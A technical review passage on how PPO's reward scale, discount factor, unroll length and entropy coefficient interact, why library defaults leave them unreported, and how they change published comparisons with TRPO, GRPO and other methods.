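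The fixed bonuses may have been too small to test the idea properly. In these runs the code left both rewards and advantages in their original units, so the largest bonus had a weight of τ = 0.003 against walker rewards of about 4 per step. At this weight, the log-odds between two actions with ΔQ = 1 would be 333. If the code had normalised advantages with D = 10, τ = 0.0003 would have given a bonus of the same strength.

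This objection does not apply to the constraints, because their weight started at 1, over 300 times the largest fixed coefficient, and could rise to a million. On HalfCheetah the choice of target hardly mattered, and Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that the benefit came from the strong initial weight. That would fit Ahmed and colleagues' result that entropy helps early in training and should then fade. The lack of benefit on the other four robots is fairly convincing for tasks like these, which give a reward at almost every step, but it doesn't show whether entropy regularisation helps when rewards are rare.

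### How γ changes the weight of entropy

Return-based reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, so the divisor depends on γ. If rewards vary independently with standard deviation σ, the divisor is about σ/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3σ at γ = 0.9 and 7.1σ at γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore shrinks the scaled rewards to about a third. Where the code does not normalise advantages, this triples the weight of entropy relative to an immediate reward.

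But γ also changes ΔQ. If the better action raises every later reward by d, then ΔQ = d/(1 − γ), which is ten times as large at γ = 0.99 as at 0.9. Combining the two effects gives:

| What the better action improves | Change in ΔQ from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 | Change after return-based scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the immediate reward | None | 3.1 times smaller |
| Every later reward | 10 times larger | 3.2 times larger |

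The higher γ makes the policy more random in choices with brief effects and less random in choices with lasting ones, so no single new value of τ can compensate for both.

The divisor can change far more when rewards are not independent. The steady walker earns 4 at every step, so over its first episode the running sum climbs from 4 to 40 at γ = 0.9 and to 400 at γ = 0.99. The standard deviation of that sum over 1,000 steps is about 2.6 at γ = 0.9 and 79 at γ = 0.99. Dividing by these gives the learner rewards of about 1.5 and 0.05, a 30-fold difference that a paper would describe only as a change of discount.

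Advantage normalisation cancels the divisor in the policy's loss, but D itself depends on γ. If the critic is accurate and rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, GAE adds up this noise with weights of 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on. For a long unroll, this gives

D = 1/√(1 − (γλ)²)

At λ = 0.95, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases D from 1.9 to 2.9, so the weight of the entropy bonus in reward units rises by about half, even though c has cancelled.

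The reward scale and γ also interact through the critic, because its targets grow roughly in proportion to c/(1 − γ). The clearest measurement of this interaction comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who found in runs without an entropy bonus that raising γ to 1 helped PPO considerably only when rewards were scaled.

### How K changes it

Unroll length also affects D, because truncated advantage estimates add up fewer steps of noise. With an accurate critic, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and the same independent rewards, D averages about 2.9 for K = 2,048 and 1.9 for K = 8. Under advantage normalisation, shortening the unrolls this much weakens the entropy bonus by about a third. If the critic is inaccurate, shortening the unrolls can instead increase D, because estimates near the end of an unroll include the critic's full error at the last state.

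K can also change the number of gradient steps, and then c and γ determine whether there are enough of them. In the reference settings for robots, doubling K to 4,096 while keeping one environment and 32 minibatches cuts a run of a million environment steps from 488 iterations to 244, halving the number of gradient steps.

At γ = 0.99, the critic's output layer needs at least 64 iterations to reach the steady walker's value of 400, so both runs are long enough. At γ = 0.999, the value at the start of an episode is about 2,500, which takes at least 400 iterations to reach. The run with K = 2,048 could be just long enough for this, but the run with K = 4,096 is too short. The critic's learning speed alone could therefore reverse the result of a comparison of unroll lengths between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. Dividing the rewards by 100 would remove the problem, as would fixing the minibatch size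 so that both runs take the same number of gradient steps.

With fewer updates, the policy also moves less far from its random start towards the probabilities that c/τ implies. In a short run, a larger K can therefore leave the policy more random, which can be mistaken for the effect of a larger entropy bonus.

### The pairs compared

| Pair | How they interact | What normalisation does | Basis |
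|---|---|---|---|
| c and τ | The final policy depends on c/τ | Advantage normalisation and return-based scaling each cancel c; advantage normalisation makes the bonus worth τD | Derived |
| c and γ | The critic's targets grow with c/(1 − γ) | Value normalisation largely cancels this; return-based scaling cancels c but makes the reward scale depend on γ | Derived, and measured by Nguyen and colleagues |
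| c and K | Larger rewards need more critic updates, and a larger K can leave fewer | Value normalisation and return-based scaling largely cancel this | Derived |
| γ and τ | γ changes ΔQ and the divisor in return-based scaling | Advantage normalisation cancels the divisor, but D still depends on γ | Derived |
| γ and K | (γλ)ᴷ sets how much of the GAE sum an unroll misses | No normalisation cancels this | Derived; Mayor and colleagues varied both |
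| K and τ | K changes the number of updates and the critic's errors | Advantage normalisation adds a further effect through D | Derived |

The derivations show the direction of an effect under simple assumptions, but not how much it changes the score. Mayor and colleagues found that a longer unroll helped at every discount they tried, so in their games the interaction between γ and K was too weak to reverse the result. A direct test of c and τ would train PPO on a grid of both values, once with advantage normalisation and once without. The scores should depend mostly on τ with normalisation and mostly on c/τ without it.

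### Searches over several settings

Automatic searches show which combinations work well together, though they rarely reveal why. Meier and Mujika tuned Brax's version of PPO separately for three simulated robots, with 200 training runs for each. The searches chose these values:

| Setting | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scale c | 0.245 | 5.58 | 0.153 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.991 | 0.923 | 0.991 |
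| Unroll length K | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entropy coefficient τ | 0.00062 | 0.0020 | 0.0209 |
| c/τ | 396 | 2,790 | 7.3 |
| c/(1 − γ) | 28 | 73 | 17 |

(The last two rows are calculated from the others.)

Ant's reward scale is 36 times Humanoid's, but its effective horizon is 13 steps, compared with Humanoid's 113. As a result, c/(1 − γ), the size of the critic's targets per unit of reward, differs by only a factor of about four. One would expect this if the critic learns best from targets of a certain size and tuning c in the search compensated for γ. Three robots are too few to establish this, especially since their rewards also differ in size.

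The ratio c/τ differs by a factor of 380 between Ant and Humanoid. If the code left the advantages unnormalised, the Humanoid policy had a far stronger incentive to stay random than the Ant policy. If it normalised them, the ratio means little, and τ alone differs by a factor of 34. The reported settings also come only from the best run the search found, and some of them may have had almost no effect on the score. Still, copying Ant's values of c and γ to Humanoid without searching again would be a poor way to set up a baseline.

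In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) compared tuning the algorithm's settings and the reward separately with tuning them together. In many tasks the reward is a sum of several terms, such as one for moving forward and one for staying upright, and they varied the weight of each. For PPO they also searched over seven settings, including γ, λ and τ but not K. Each search was allowed the equivalent of 133 full training runs and was repeated five times. They scored the agents by a separate measure of success, so that changing the reward could not directly change the score.

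| Task and measure | Baseline | Reward weights tuned | Settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, landing time (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Ant, distance | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, distance | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |

On Humanoid, tuning the reward weights alone gained 268 and tuning the settings alone gained 630. Tuning both gained 1,237, well above their sum of 898. This suggests that the best settings depend on the reward. There was no such effect on Ant, where tuning the reward weights added nothing.

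The researchers also mapped PPO's results on LunarLander for pairs of one setting and one reward weight, using 100 values of each and ten seeds per combination. The best γ and λ changed considerably with the weight on approaching the landing pad, but the best learning rate hardly changed. This is direct evidence that the best discount can depend on the reward function, even when the measure of success stays the same.

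The study is weaker evidence about the reward scale c, because changing the weights alters both the size of the total reward and the balance between its parts. In the best Humanoid run, the weight on forward movement rose from 1.25 to 9.28 while the weight on staying upright fell from 5 to 2.82. The researchers separated the overall scale from the balance only for SAC. When they tuned both the reward and the settings, searching over the scale separately raised the result on Ant from 7,625 to 8,199 but made no significant difference on Humanoid.

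Even this unusually thorough paper leaves some doubt about its entropy settings. It gives the search range for PPO's τ as 0 to 0.1 but lists 0.345 for the best run on Ant, so anyone trying to reproduce that run has to find out which figure is wrong.

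## Why the settings often go unreported

Researchers can leave a setting out of a paper without meaning to, often because someone else chose the value years earlier and stored it in a file the researchers never had to open.

### Where the values come from

In OpenAI's Baselines code, the defaults file for PPO contains γ, K and τ but not the reward scaling. The wrappers that handle reward scaling, VecNormalize for simulated robots and ClipRewardEnv for Atari, are outside the PPO folder, so a researcher who copies PPO's settings into an appendix will miss it. The ICLR Blog Track post labels both wrappers as environment preprocessing. The label is accurate, but it makes it easy to think of the reward scale as part of the task, so that naming the task, such as "Walker2d", seems enough to specify it.

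Environment libraries have their own defaults. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found that the Gym library let an Atari episode run for more than 108,000 frames, while its successor Gymnasium stopped it at 108,000. If a paper mentions only "Atari", readers can't tell which limit applied.

A value can also come from the training library without appearing in the researcher's own code. *mujoco config*, a published settings file for PPO on simulated robots, sets the entropy coefficient to 0, but its line for γ = 0.99 is only a comment, so training uses the library's default. If that default changed, the file would still show 0.99. In Stable Baselines, the default unroll length K is 128 and the default entropy coefficient τ is 0.01, but *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* lists 2,048 and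 0 for its successor, Stable-Baselines3. A script that relied on the defaults would lose its entropy bonus and use unrolls 16 times as long after moving to the newer library.

For Atari, Baselines sets the number of environments N to the number of processors in the computer. With K = 128, the batch is therefore 1,024 transitions on a machine with 8 processors and 8,192 on one with 64.

Other projects keep separate settings for each task. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) introduces a collection of simulated robot tasks and gives PPO settings for each family of tasks, with exceptions for individual ones. The reward scale is 0.1, 1 or 10, γ ranges from 0.95 to 0.995, and K ranges from 10 to 100. If a paper says "We used the Playground settings", readers can identify the values only if it also names the task and the version of the settings file.

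Inconsistent names and misleading comments add to the confusion. Unroll length is `nsteps` in Baselines, `unroll_length` in Brax, `rollout_length` in nnx-ppo's *Training parameters* and `time_horizon` in Unity's *Training Configuration File*. A reader could easily mistake `time_horizon` for the effective horizon, which depends on γ. In *mujoco config*, the comment beside the value-clipping option describes it as advantage normalisation.

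### Defaults in six libraries

The table gives the default values. CleanRL has a separate PPO file for each type of task and copies the code-level optimisations from Baselines. RLlib is a library for training on many machines. Freeman, Frey and colleagues introduced Brax in 2021. It is a physics simulator with its own PPO code, which Playground also uses.

| Library | Reward scaling | γ | K | N | τ |
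|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines, robots | Running standard deviation, then clipping | 0.99 | 2,048 | 1 | 0 |
| Baselines, Atari | Sign only | 0.99 | 128 | Number of processors | 0.01 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | None, unless the user adds a wrapper | 0.99 | 2,048 | Chosen by the user | 0 |
| CleanRL, robots | As in Baselines | 0.99 | 2,048 | 1 | 0 |
| CleanRL, Atari | Sign only | 0.99 | 128 | 8 | 0.01 |
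| RLlib | None, except on Atari | 0.99 | 200 in a 2022 version | Depends on the number of workers | 0 |
| Brax | × 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| *MuJoCo Playground*, control tasks | × 10 | 0.995 | 30 | 2,048 | 0.01 |
| *MuJoCo Playground*, walking robots | × 1 | 0.97 | 20 | 8,192 | 0.01 |

One paper could train PPO on the walker with Baselines and another with Stable-Baselines3, and both could list the same settings (γ = 0.99, K = 2,048 and τ = 0), but only the first would scale its rewards. This difference also affects value clipping, according to a comment in the Stable-Baselines3 code.

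The last three rows describe the same PPO code, but the effective horizon is 10 steps with Brax's own defaults, 200 on Playground's control tasks and 33 on its walking robots, so "Brax PPO with default settings" could refer to any of these three horizons.

### What the audits found

The nine code-level optimisations that Engstrom and colleagues found in Baselines' PPO, and that its paper omits or barely describes, are:

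1. clipping the critic's loss
2. scaling rewards by a running standard deviation
3. orthogonal starting weights, with a different scale for each layer
4. lowering Adam's learning rate during training
5. clipping rewards
6. normalising observations to mean 0 and variance 1
7. clipping observations
8. tanh units in both networks
9. limiting the combined gradient norm to 0.5

The PPO paper barely describes some of the items on the list, such as the tanh units used for the robot tasks and the falling learning rate used for Atari. Of the four settings, only reward scale is on the list.

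The list is not complete. The Stable Baselines documentation names advantage normalisation as another change that OpenAI had not documented. The ICLR Blog Track post describes 37 details: 13 that apply to every task, 9 for Atari, 9 for robots, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions with several parts. It links each one to the relevant line of code. According to the post, they are so hard to find because modular software spreads them over many files. For example, the code for PPO's starting weights is in the A2C folder.

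Nota and Thomas examined how papers describe discounting. To avoid cherry-picking, they included every policy-gradient algorithm in Stable Baselines: A3C (with its variant A2C), ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, SAC, TD3 and TRPO. They read each paper and several implementations, and checked whether the code left out the factor γᵗ, whether the paper acknowledged the omission, and whether it made false or misleading claims about what the update optimises.

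The code for all eight omits the factor γᵗ, but only one paper drew attention to this. The papers on A3C and ACKTR wrongly presented the update without γᵗ as the gradient of the discounted return. The SAC paper noted that discounting usually applies only to the rewards, but its claim about what such methods optimise instead went beyond what its source supported. Nota and Thomas judged three other papers misleading to some degree. They did not fault the PPO paper, which describes its update for a fixed batch of data and so avoids the question.

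The sample is small but includes some of the most cited papers in the field. It also shows a kind of omission that a settings table can't fix, since a paper can report γ = 0.99 correctly and still mislead readers about where the code applies it.

Hundal and colleagues searched for papers that treat different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. From the 5,449 papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICML in 2023, they kept those with "Reinforcement Learning" in the title and references to at least two of five popular libraries. This produced 16 examples, and they found seven more elsewhere. Some of the 23 papers used an implementation other than the original. Others switched between implementations of the same algorithm within one study. For example, one paper used different SAC code for its single-agent and multi-agent experiments.

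The second practice is more serious, because the change of code could explain the difference in results. Using someone else's PPO can be fair if every method in the comparison builds on the same code. The count of 23 is also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Hundal and colleagues don't report how many papers passed their filter. The filter would also miss papers that never name their library, and those papers probably have the worst reporting.

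These audits show that important details of well-known algorithms went undocumented, but none of them counts how many papers omit reward scale, γ, K or τ.

### Possible causes

Page limits account for some omissions. Nota and Thomas, for example, left out their analysis of DDPG and TRPO for lack of space. But page limits don't explain well why the PPO paper omits reward scaling. The paper seems to have appeared only as a preprint, and its appendix has tables of settings that had room for another row.

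There is better evidence that settings go unreported by convention. The PPO implementations in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 are both modelled on Baselines, and researchers inherit the choices of whichever library they use. Some choices no longer have a known origin, such as the Atari wrapper that presses the fire button at the start of an episode in games that wait for it. The ICLR Blog Track post "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" found no paper that introduced this wrapper, and reports hearsay that nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from.

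Many researchers probably also don't know that the details differ, or don't expect them to matter. Even library developers had missed some of the differences, so users could hardly have reported them. Hundal and colleagues believe the inconsistencies they found were oversights in complex software, and the replies to their bug reports support this. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL looked again and found two more inconsistencies, in the handling of time limits and in value clipping. The developers of another library, Tianshou, traced its poor results to a misleading code example.

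Some researchers may also omit the settings deliberately, because reporting them would show that the new method was tuned carefully while PPO was run with defaults. The audits contain no evidence of this, but they couldn't have detected it, because the same information is missing whether the omission was careless or deliberate. Distinguishing the two would require experiment logs or candid answers from the researchers.

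*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) shows that methods can also be treated unevenly when the settings are reported. The paper compares the new type of policy it proposes with ordinary PPO on ten Playground tasks. For PPO, it reports the average score for each of 30 combinations of learning rate and clipping threshold, with five seeds per task. This tuning raised PPO's average by 20%, from 556.0 to 667.8. However, γ, K and the reward scale stayed at Playground's values throughout. PPO also kept Playground's entropy coefficient of 0.01, while the new method ran without an entropy bonus. The appendix reports this difference but includes no PPO run without the bonus, so readers can't tell whether PPO would also have benefited from removing it.

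### What released code and appendices leave out

Leaving final values out of the main text often matters little if the appendix or the released code contains them. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, for example, recovered the settings that Playground had published. Its settings table matches Playground's on all four settings and on N, including the lower γ for two of the tasks.

Even good tables can contain errors. Playground's table for a vision-based task in which an arm picks up a cube lists the reward scale twice, first as 1.0 and then as 0.1. The second value presumably overrides the first, but readers would have to check the code to be sure.

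The batch size can cause a larger misunderstanding. In Playground's control tasks, each iteration uses 1,024 × 32 × 30 = 983,040 steps, because Brax's "batch size" of 1,024 counts unrolls of K = 30 steps and there are 32 minibatches. Each of the 2,048 environments contributes 16 unrolls in a row. A run of 60 million steps therefore has about 61 iterations. Someone working from the table alone might multiply 2,048 environments by K = 30, get 61,440 steps per iteration, and expect 977 iterations.

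Values that work in one program may also fail in another. *Phase 5.1 PPO* is the working log of a team that trained its own PPO code on Playground's tasks. When the team collected several unrolls per iteration and copied Brax's settings, all the results in that round got worse. The log is informal and covers only one team's attempt, but Hundal and colleagues also found large differences between PPO libraries given the same settings.

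Running the original code avoids these problems if the code still runs. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, projects with one common installation method failed about 80% of the time, though this figure is an impression rather than a measurement. According to its README, MuJoCo Playground's training script gives slightly different results from the script used for the paper, and the lower numerical precision of some graphics cards can make training less stable.

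Reading code closely enough to find these settings also takes a lot of work. OpenAI released its PPO code in July 2017, but the list of 37 details appeared only in March 2022, after its authors had gone through the repository's history to decide which version to treat as official. A reader can't do this for every baseline in every paper.

Code and appendices usually don't show how the researchers chose the values. Playground's appendix gives the final settings but not the ranges searched, the number of runs, or the settings that failed. For the humanoid robot G1, Playground changes all four settings and N from the defaults for walking robots, and it uses the same values for another humanoid, T1. The team may have tuned them on one robot and copied them to the other, or tuned them on both. On the control tasks, PPO has a reward scale of 10 and γ = 0.995, while SAC has a reward scale of 1 and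 γ = 0.99. These may be the best values for each algorithm, or the team may have tuned one algorithm far more than the other.

The number of settings tried for each method affects a comparison even if every final value is public. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores under randomly chosen settings follow the same normal distribution. On average, the best of 5 attempts is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.87, so the method with more attempts looks better by about 0.7 standard deviations. Anyone who reruns both methods with the published settings may well see the same gap. A repository's history might include a few of the discarded values, but it won't include runs that nobody saved.

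## How the settings change which method appears best

Researchers widely attributed PPO's lead over its predecessor, TRPO, to the clipped objective. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training both algorithms with and without the extra optimizations in PPO's code. On one robot these optimizations accounted for most of PPO's lead, and on another they put TRPO ahead.

### PPO and TRPO with the same extras

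TRPO maximises the average of ρₜÂₜ, the same quantity that PPO clips, but it sets an explicit limit on how far each update may move the policy:

maximise E[ρₜÂₜ] subject to E[KL(old policy, new policy)] ≤ δ

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For two normal distributions of the same width w whose centres are a distance m apart, it equals m²/(2w²), and the divergences for separate torques add up. In this study, plain TRPO limited the KL divergence to δ = 0.04 on the walker, so one update could shift the centres of all six torques by about 0.12w each. TRPO uses second derivatives to choose a direction and then shortens the step until the policy is within the limit. PPO instead uses clipping to keep the new policy close to the old one, which takes less computation.

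Engstrom and colleagues trained four versions on three simulated robots, with at least 80 agents behind each score:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

On Hopper, the usual PPO code scores 470 points higher than plain TRPO. Adding that code's extras to TRPO cuts the lead to 47 points, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores then overlap. On Humanoid, the same change takes PPO from 220 points ahead to 224 behind, with intervals that are far apart. On Walker2d, PPO stays ahead, but its lead falls from 501 to 242.

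In the study, the largest difference due to the extras is greater than the largest difference due to the algorithm on all three robots: 557 versus 242 on Walker2d, 421 versus 99 on Hopper and 444 versus 224 on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect when both versions have the extras or both lack them.

That conclusion is too strong for two of the robots. On Humanoid, the extras raised PPO's score by only 132 points, less than the 224-point gap between PPO and TRPO when both had them. On Walker2d, they raised TRPO's score by 259 points, about as much as the 242-point gap that remained between the two algorithms. The data support the narrower claim that comparing PPO with the extras to TRPO without them gives little evidence about the clipped objective.

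The extras also changed how PPO behaved during training. On Humanoid, the divergence between successive policies kept rising in plain PPO, but with the extras it peaked halfway through and then fell. Both versions repeatedly exceeded the probability ratio limits that the clip is supposed to enforce.

### What the comparison with TRPO leaves open

All four versions that Engstrom and colleagues tested used γ = 0.99, K = 2,048 and an entropy coefficient of 0, so reward scale was the only one of this report's four settings that varied. It changed together with observation normalisation, starting weights and other details, so the four scores don't show how much it contributed.

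A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of reward scaling. The researchers trained PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d with all 16 combinations of reward scaling, value clipping, the special starting weights and a falling learning rate. They picked the best learning rate for each combination and ran five seeds. PPO reached its highest scores only with reward scaling, the special starting weights and the falling learning rate, and each of the three had a large effect. But these runs did not include TRPO, so they can't show whether reward scaling alone would change which algorithm comes first.

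The tuning was also uneven. PPO's extras came straight from Baselines, while the researchers searched over different configurations of the extras for TRPO and let its limit δ change during training. The improved TRPO clipped its gradients. The settings tables list −1 for PPO and the two plain versions, which presumably means no clipping. On Humanoid, where the order reversed, the improved TRPO also used λ = 0.85, while the other versions used 0.95. A carefully tuned TRPO can therefore reach 1,030 on Humanoid, but part of its lead over PPO may come from the extra tuning.

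Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clip from PPO and searched for extras that worked well without it. This version scored 831 on Humanoid, roughly matching ordinary PPO, and 2,867 on Walker2d, 425 points below PPO. It scored 2,371 on Hopper. The search selected policy learning rates five to seven and a half times lower than PPO's, and smaller steps, like the clip, keep the policy close to the old one. The selected entropy coefficients differed in sign across tasks: −0.01 on Walker2d, −0.005 on Hopper and 0.005 on Humanoid. The clip may be replaceable, but these runs removed it and changed other settings at the same time.

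### The same comparison over ten million steps

Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, compared PPO and TRPO again while testing a method of their own. They trained for 10 million steps, with five runs per version, and also used γ = 0.99, K = 2,048 and no entropy bonus. Their extras included return-based reward scaling and a change of λ from 1 to 0.95. These are the final scores on four of the six robot tasks:

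| Task | PPO, plain | TRPO, plain | PPO with extras | TRPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,281 | 2,382 | 2,051 | 1,979 |
| Walker2d | 424 | 2,454 | 1,490 | 4,473 |
| Ant | −40 | 1,716 | 59 | 4,682 |
| Humanoid | 448 | 449 | 529 | 4,414 |

Tomar and colleagues conclude that TRPO consistently beats PPO. The exception is Hopper with extras, where PPO scores 72 points higher, a difference well within the uncertainty.

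The length of training changed the result on Ant. TRPO and PPO both scored about 1,000 after a million steps, a common stopping point, so a study that ended there would have reported a tie. With further training, TRPO kept improving while PPO lost nearly everything it had learned.

However, PPO's scores are so low that its settings, which came from the original PPO paper, were probably poor for runs of this length. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' comparison of policy losses, the best 5% of configurations on an older version of Humanoid averaged at least 1,630 over the first two million steps, about three times what PPO reached here after ten million. The results are good evidence that the ranking can depend on when training stops, but weak evidence that TRPO is the better algorithm.

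### A normalisation that helped the new method

Extras can also favour a new method over TRPO. Q-Prop, a policy-gradient method from 2017, tries to reduce noise by subtracting a learned function φ of the state and action from the advantage. It then adds a correction so that the average gradient stays the same:

g = E[∇log π(a|s) (Â − φ(s,a))] + E[∇Eₐ[φ(s,a)]]

In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found that Q-Prop's code divided the bracket in the first term by its standard deviation σ̂ but did not divide the correction. This made the correction too large by a factor of σ̂ relative to the first term, so the two no longer balanced. They compared the original code with TRPO and with a version that normalised both terms, and found that the uneven normalisation was crucial to Q-Prop's published gains.

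This also made the reward scale matter, which is not apparent from the Q-Prop paper's description of the method. Once φ has adapted, multiplying all rewards by c multiplies Â, φ and σ̂ by c. The first term then stays the same, but the correction is multiplied by c. If both terms were normalised, c would cancel in both.

### Reward clipping and the DreamerV3 techniques

In a cleaner example from Sullivan and colleagues, a single setting determines whether a new version of PPO looks better than the old one. They added five DreamerV3 techniques to PPO. Symlog and percentile scaling deal with large returns. With twohot encoding, the critic assigns probabilities to 255 possible values instead of predicting one number. The fourth technique keeps the critic close to a moving average of its earlier versions, and the fifth mixes 1% of uniformly random choice into the policy.

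The experiments covered 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and 35 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems whose episode returns all lie between 0 and 1,000. Atari runs used three seeds per game and control runs used five per task. The experiments took about 8,000 GPU hours and development took another 4,000, mostly on Nvidia A100s. Every run used the default γ = 0.99, K = 128 and τ = 0.01.

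On Atari with reward clipping, adding all the techniques to PPO barely changed its scores. Without reward clipping, PPO scored much higher with the techniques than without them, and recovered most of the performance of PPO with reward clipping. On the control tasks, where the returns already had a convenient range, the techniques made PPO worse.

A paper could truthfully claim a large improvement over PPO if it reported only the Atari runs without reward clipping, or no improvement if it reported only the runs with clipping. In either case, it could describe its baseline as PPO with standard settings, because libraries often treat reward clipping as part of the environment.

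The researchers also added the techniques one at a time. Symlog alone greatly improved the unclipped runs but hurt the clipped ones. Percentile scaling, the moving average and the random choices each helped slightly without clipping and hurt slightly with it. Twohot encoding seemed a poor addition with or without clipping. This pattern fits the explanation that the techniques help by bringing large returns into a range the critic can learn.

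The unclipped baseline may have been weaker than necessary because it used settings that CleanRL had chosen for clipped rewards, including value clipping with a threshold of 0.1. With 128 environments and K = 128, each iteration uses 16,384 steps, so 100 million steps make about 6,100 iterations. At 0.1 per iteration, the critic's prediction for a state could rise by only about 610 points over training, although updates for similar states can move it further. That is enough for many games with clipped rewards but far too little for games with scores in the millions. Sullivan and colleagues ran an automatic search over the learning rate, entropy coefficient and weight on the critic's loss, but only for the version with all the techniques. They found no improvement and kept the defaults.

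Turning off value clipping might have narrowed the gap in the runs with unclipped rewards, but the practical advice for Atari would be the same, because plain PPO with clipped rewards did slightly better than PPO with the techniques and unclipped rewards. The techniques are more useful where clipping rewards would change which policy is best.

### GRPO and PPO in classical control

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers developed for training language models, has no critic. It runs a group of episodes and compares each episode's return R with the rest of the group:

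Â = (R − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage. *Learning Without Critics?* compared GRPO with PPO on five standard control tasks, from balancing a pole (CartPole) to Humanoid, with ten seeds and a million steps per run. The first comparison gave each method its customary discount factor γ and unroll length K (γ = 0.99 and K = 128 for PPO, γ = 1 and full episodes for GRPO), and which method did better depended on the task.

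Those runs differ in the discount, the unroll length, the presence of a critic and the number of updates. On HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, eight environments supply 1,024 transitions per update for PPO and 8,000 for GRPO. In a million steps, PPO therefore makes about 976 updates and GRPO makes 125. The researchers present this comparison only as motivation and then try to separate the effects of these differences.

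One set of runs, with γ = 1 and full episodes, compared GRPO with versions of PPO that had no critic and subtracted nothing, a batch average, a moving average or a random number from the return. GRPO and these versions all performed similarly, and ordinary PPO beat them on every task except CartPole. This shows that GRPO's way of normalising returns adds little over simpler choices. The runs are weaker evidence about the critic, because ordinary PPO also used different settings (γ = 0.99 and K = 128).

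A second set of experiments varied only γ within GRPO. A value of 0.99 was often best, but on HalfCheetah GRPO did worst at γ = 1, the value used in the first comparison, and best at about 0.9. (The paper reports 0.9 as the best value there but omits it from its list of tested values.) HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so bad ones last as long as good ones, and the researchers think this makes it hard for GRPO to identify which actions mattered.

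The appendix tests ordinary PPO with each combination of discount (γ = 0.99 or 1) and unroll length (K = 128 or full episodes). Unroll length mattered more than the discount. The shorter unrolls, which bootstrap from the critic, were essential on HalfCheetah and helped on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, but hurt performance on CartPole. This suggests that PPO's advantage on HalfCheetah depends on bootstrapping, and that using the critic only as a baseline for full-episode returns would not be enough. However, with the same eight environments, longer unrolls also mean fewer updates, which could explain part of the effect.

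PPO's worse result on CartPole is also doubtful. PPO often reached the maximum score of 500 and then deteriorated, and the researchers say they did not tune it extensively, so the comparison may understate its performance.

Some of these settings depend on a component that only one method has. PPO can cut an episode after 128 steps and use its critic to estimate the remaining return, but GRPO has no critic and can't do this. A comparison can reasonably leave that difference in place if it attributes the result to the combination of critic and short unrolls. GRPO could use γ = 0.99 without any other change, however, so a fair comparison should test that setting with both methods.

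With some settings, PPO and A2C are the same algorithm. At PPO's first gradient step on a batch, the clip has no effect and the gradient of ρₜÂₜ is Âₜ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ), which is also A2C's update. If PPO takes only one step per batch and its other settings match, it is A2C. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, where the two algorithms produced exactly the same models in Stable-Baselines3. A benchmark that ranks PPO above A2C therefore compares settings. The comparison can still be useful if the main difference is the number of gradient steps, since the clip is meant to make several steps safe. If the two also differ in unroll length or normalisation, the ranking doesn't show whether the clip helped.

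### Five implementations of PPO

Scores can differ greatly even when the algorithm and its listed settings are the same. Hundal and colleagues used the PPO implementations from Baselines, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou to train agents on 56 Atari games. They matched the settings to those of the original implementation and trained five agents per game with each implementation, 1,400 in all. They counted an agent as superhuman if its average score over the last 100 training episodes exceeded that of a professional human tester.

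Agents from Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL were superhuman in half of all runs, while those from RLlib and Tianshou were superhuman in less than 15%. A PPO baseline from Tianshou would therefore be much easier to beat than one from CleanRL.

The three better implementations performed equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. The researchers searched the code for causes and found one, the longer episode limit in Baselines. Setting it to 108,000 frames, as in the other two, removed the significant difference in Atlantis, DoubleDunk and Tennis.

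| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| DoubleDunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| ChopperCommand | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

The longer limit probably raised scores in Atlantis simply by giving the agent more time to collect points, but it lowered scores in DoubleDunk and Tennis. No single correction to the published numbers would therefore make the implementations comparable.

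Hundal and colleagues found that the discrepancies remained when they switched off gradient clipping and gradient averaging, so differences in these features did not explain them. The libraries' developers later found mistakes that explain Tianshou's low scores and may explain the remaining differences among the three better implementations. RLlib's poor results remain unexplained, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have configured it incorrectly. None of the four settings was among the traced causes, which is expected because the experiment tried to match them.

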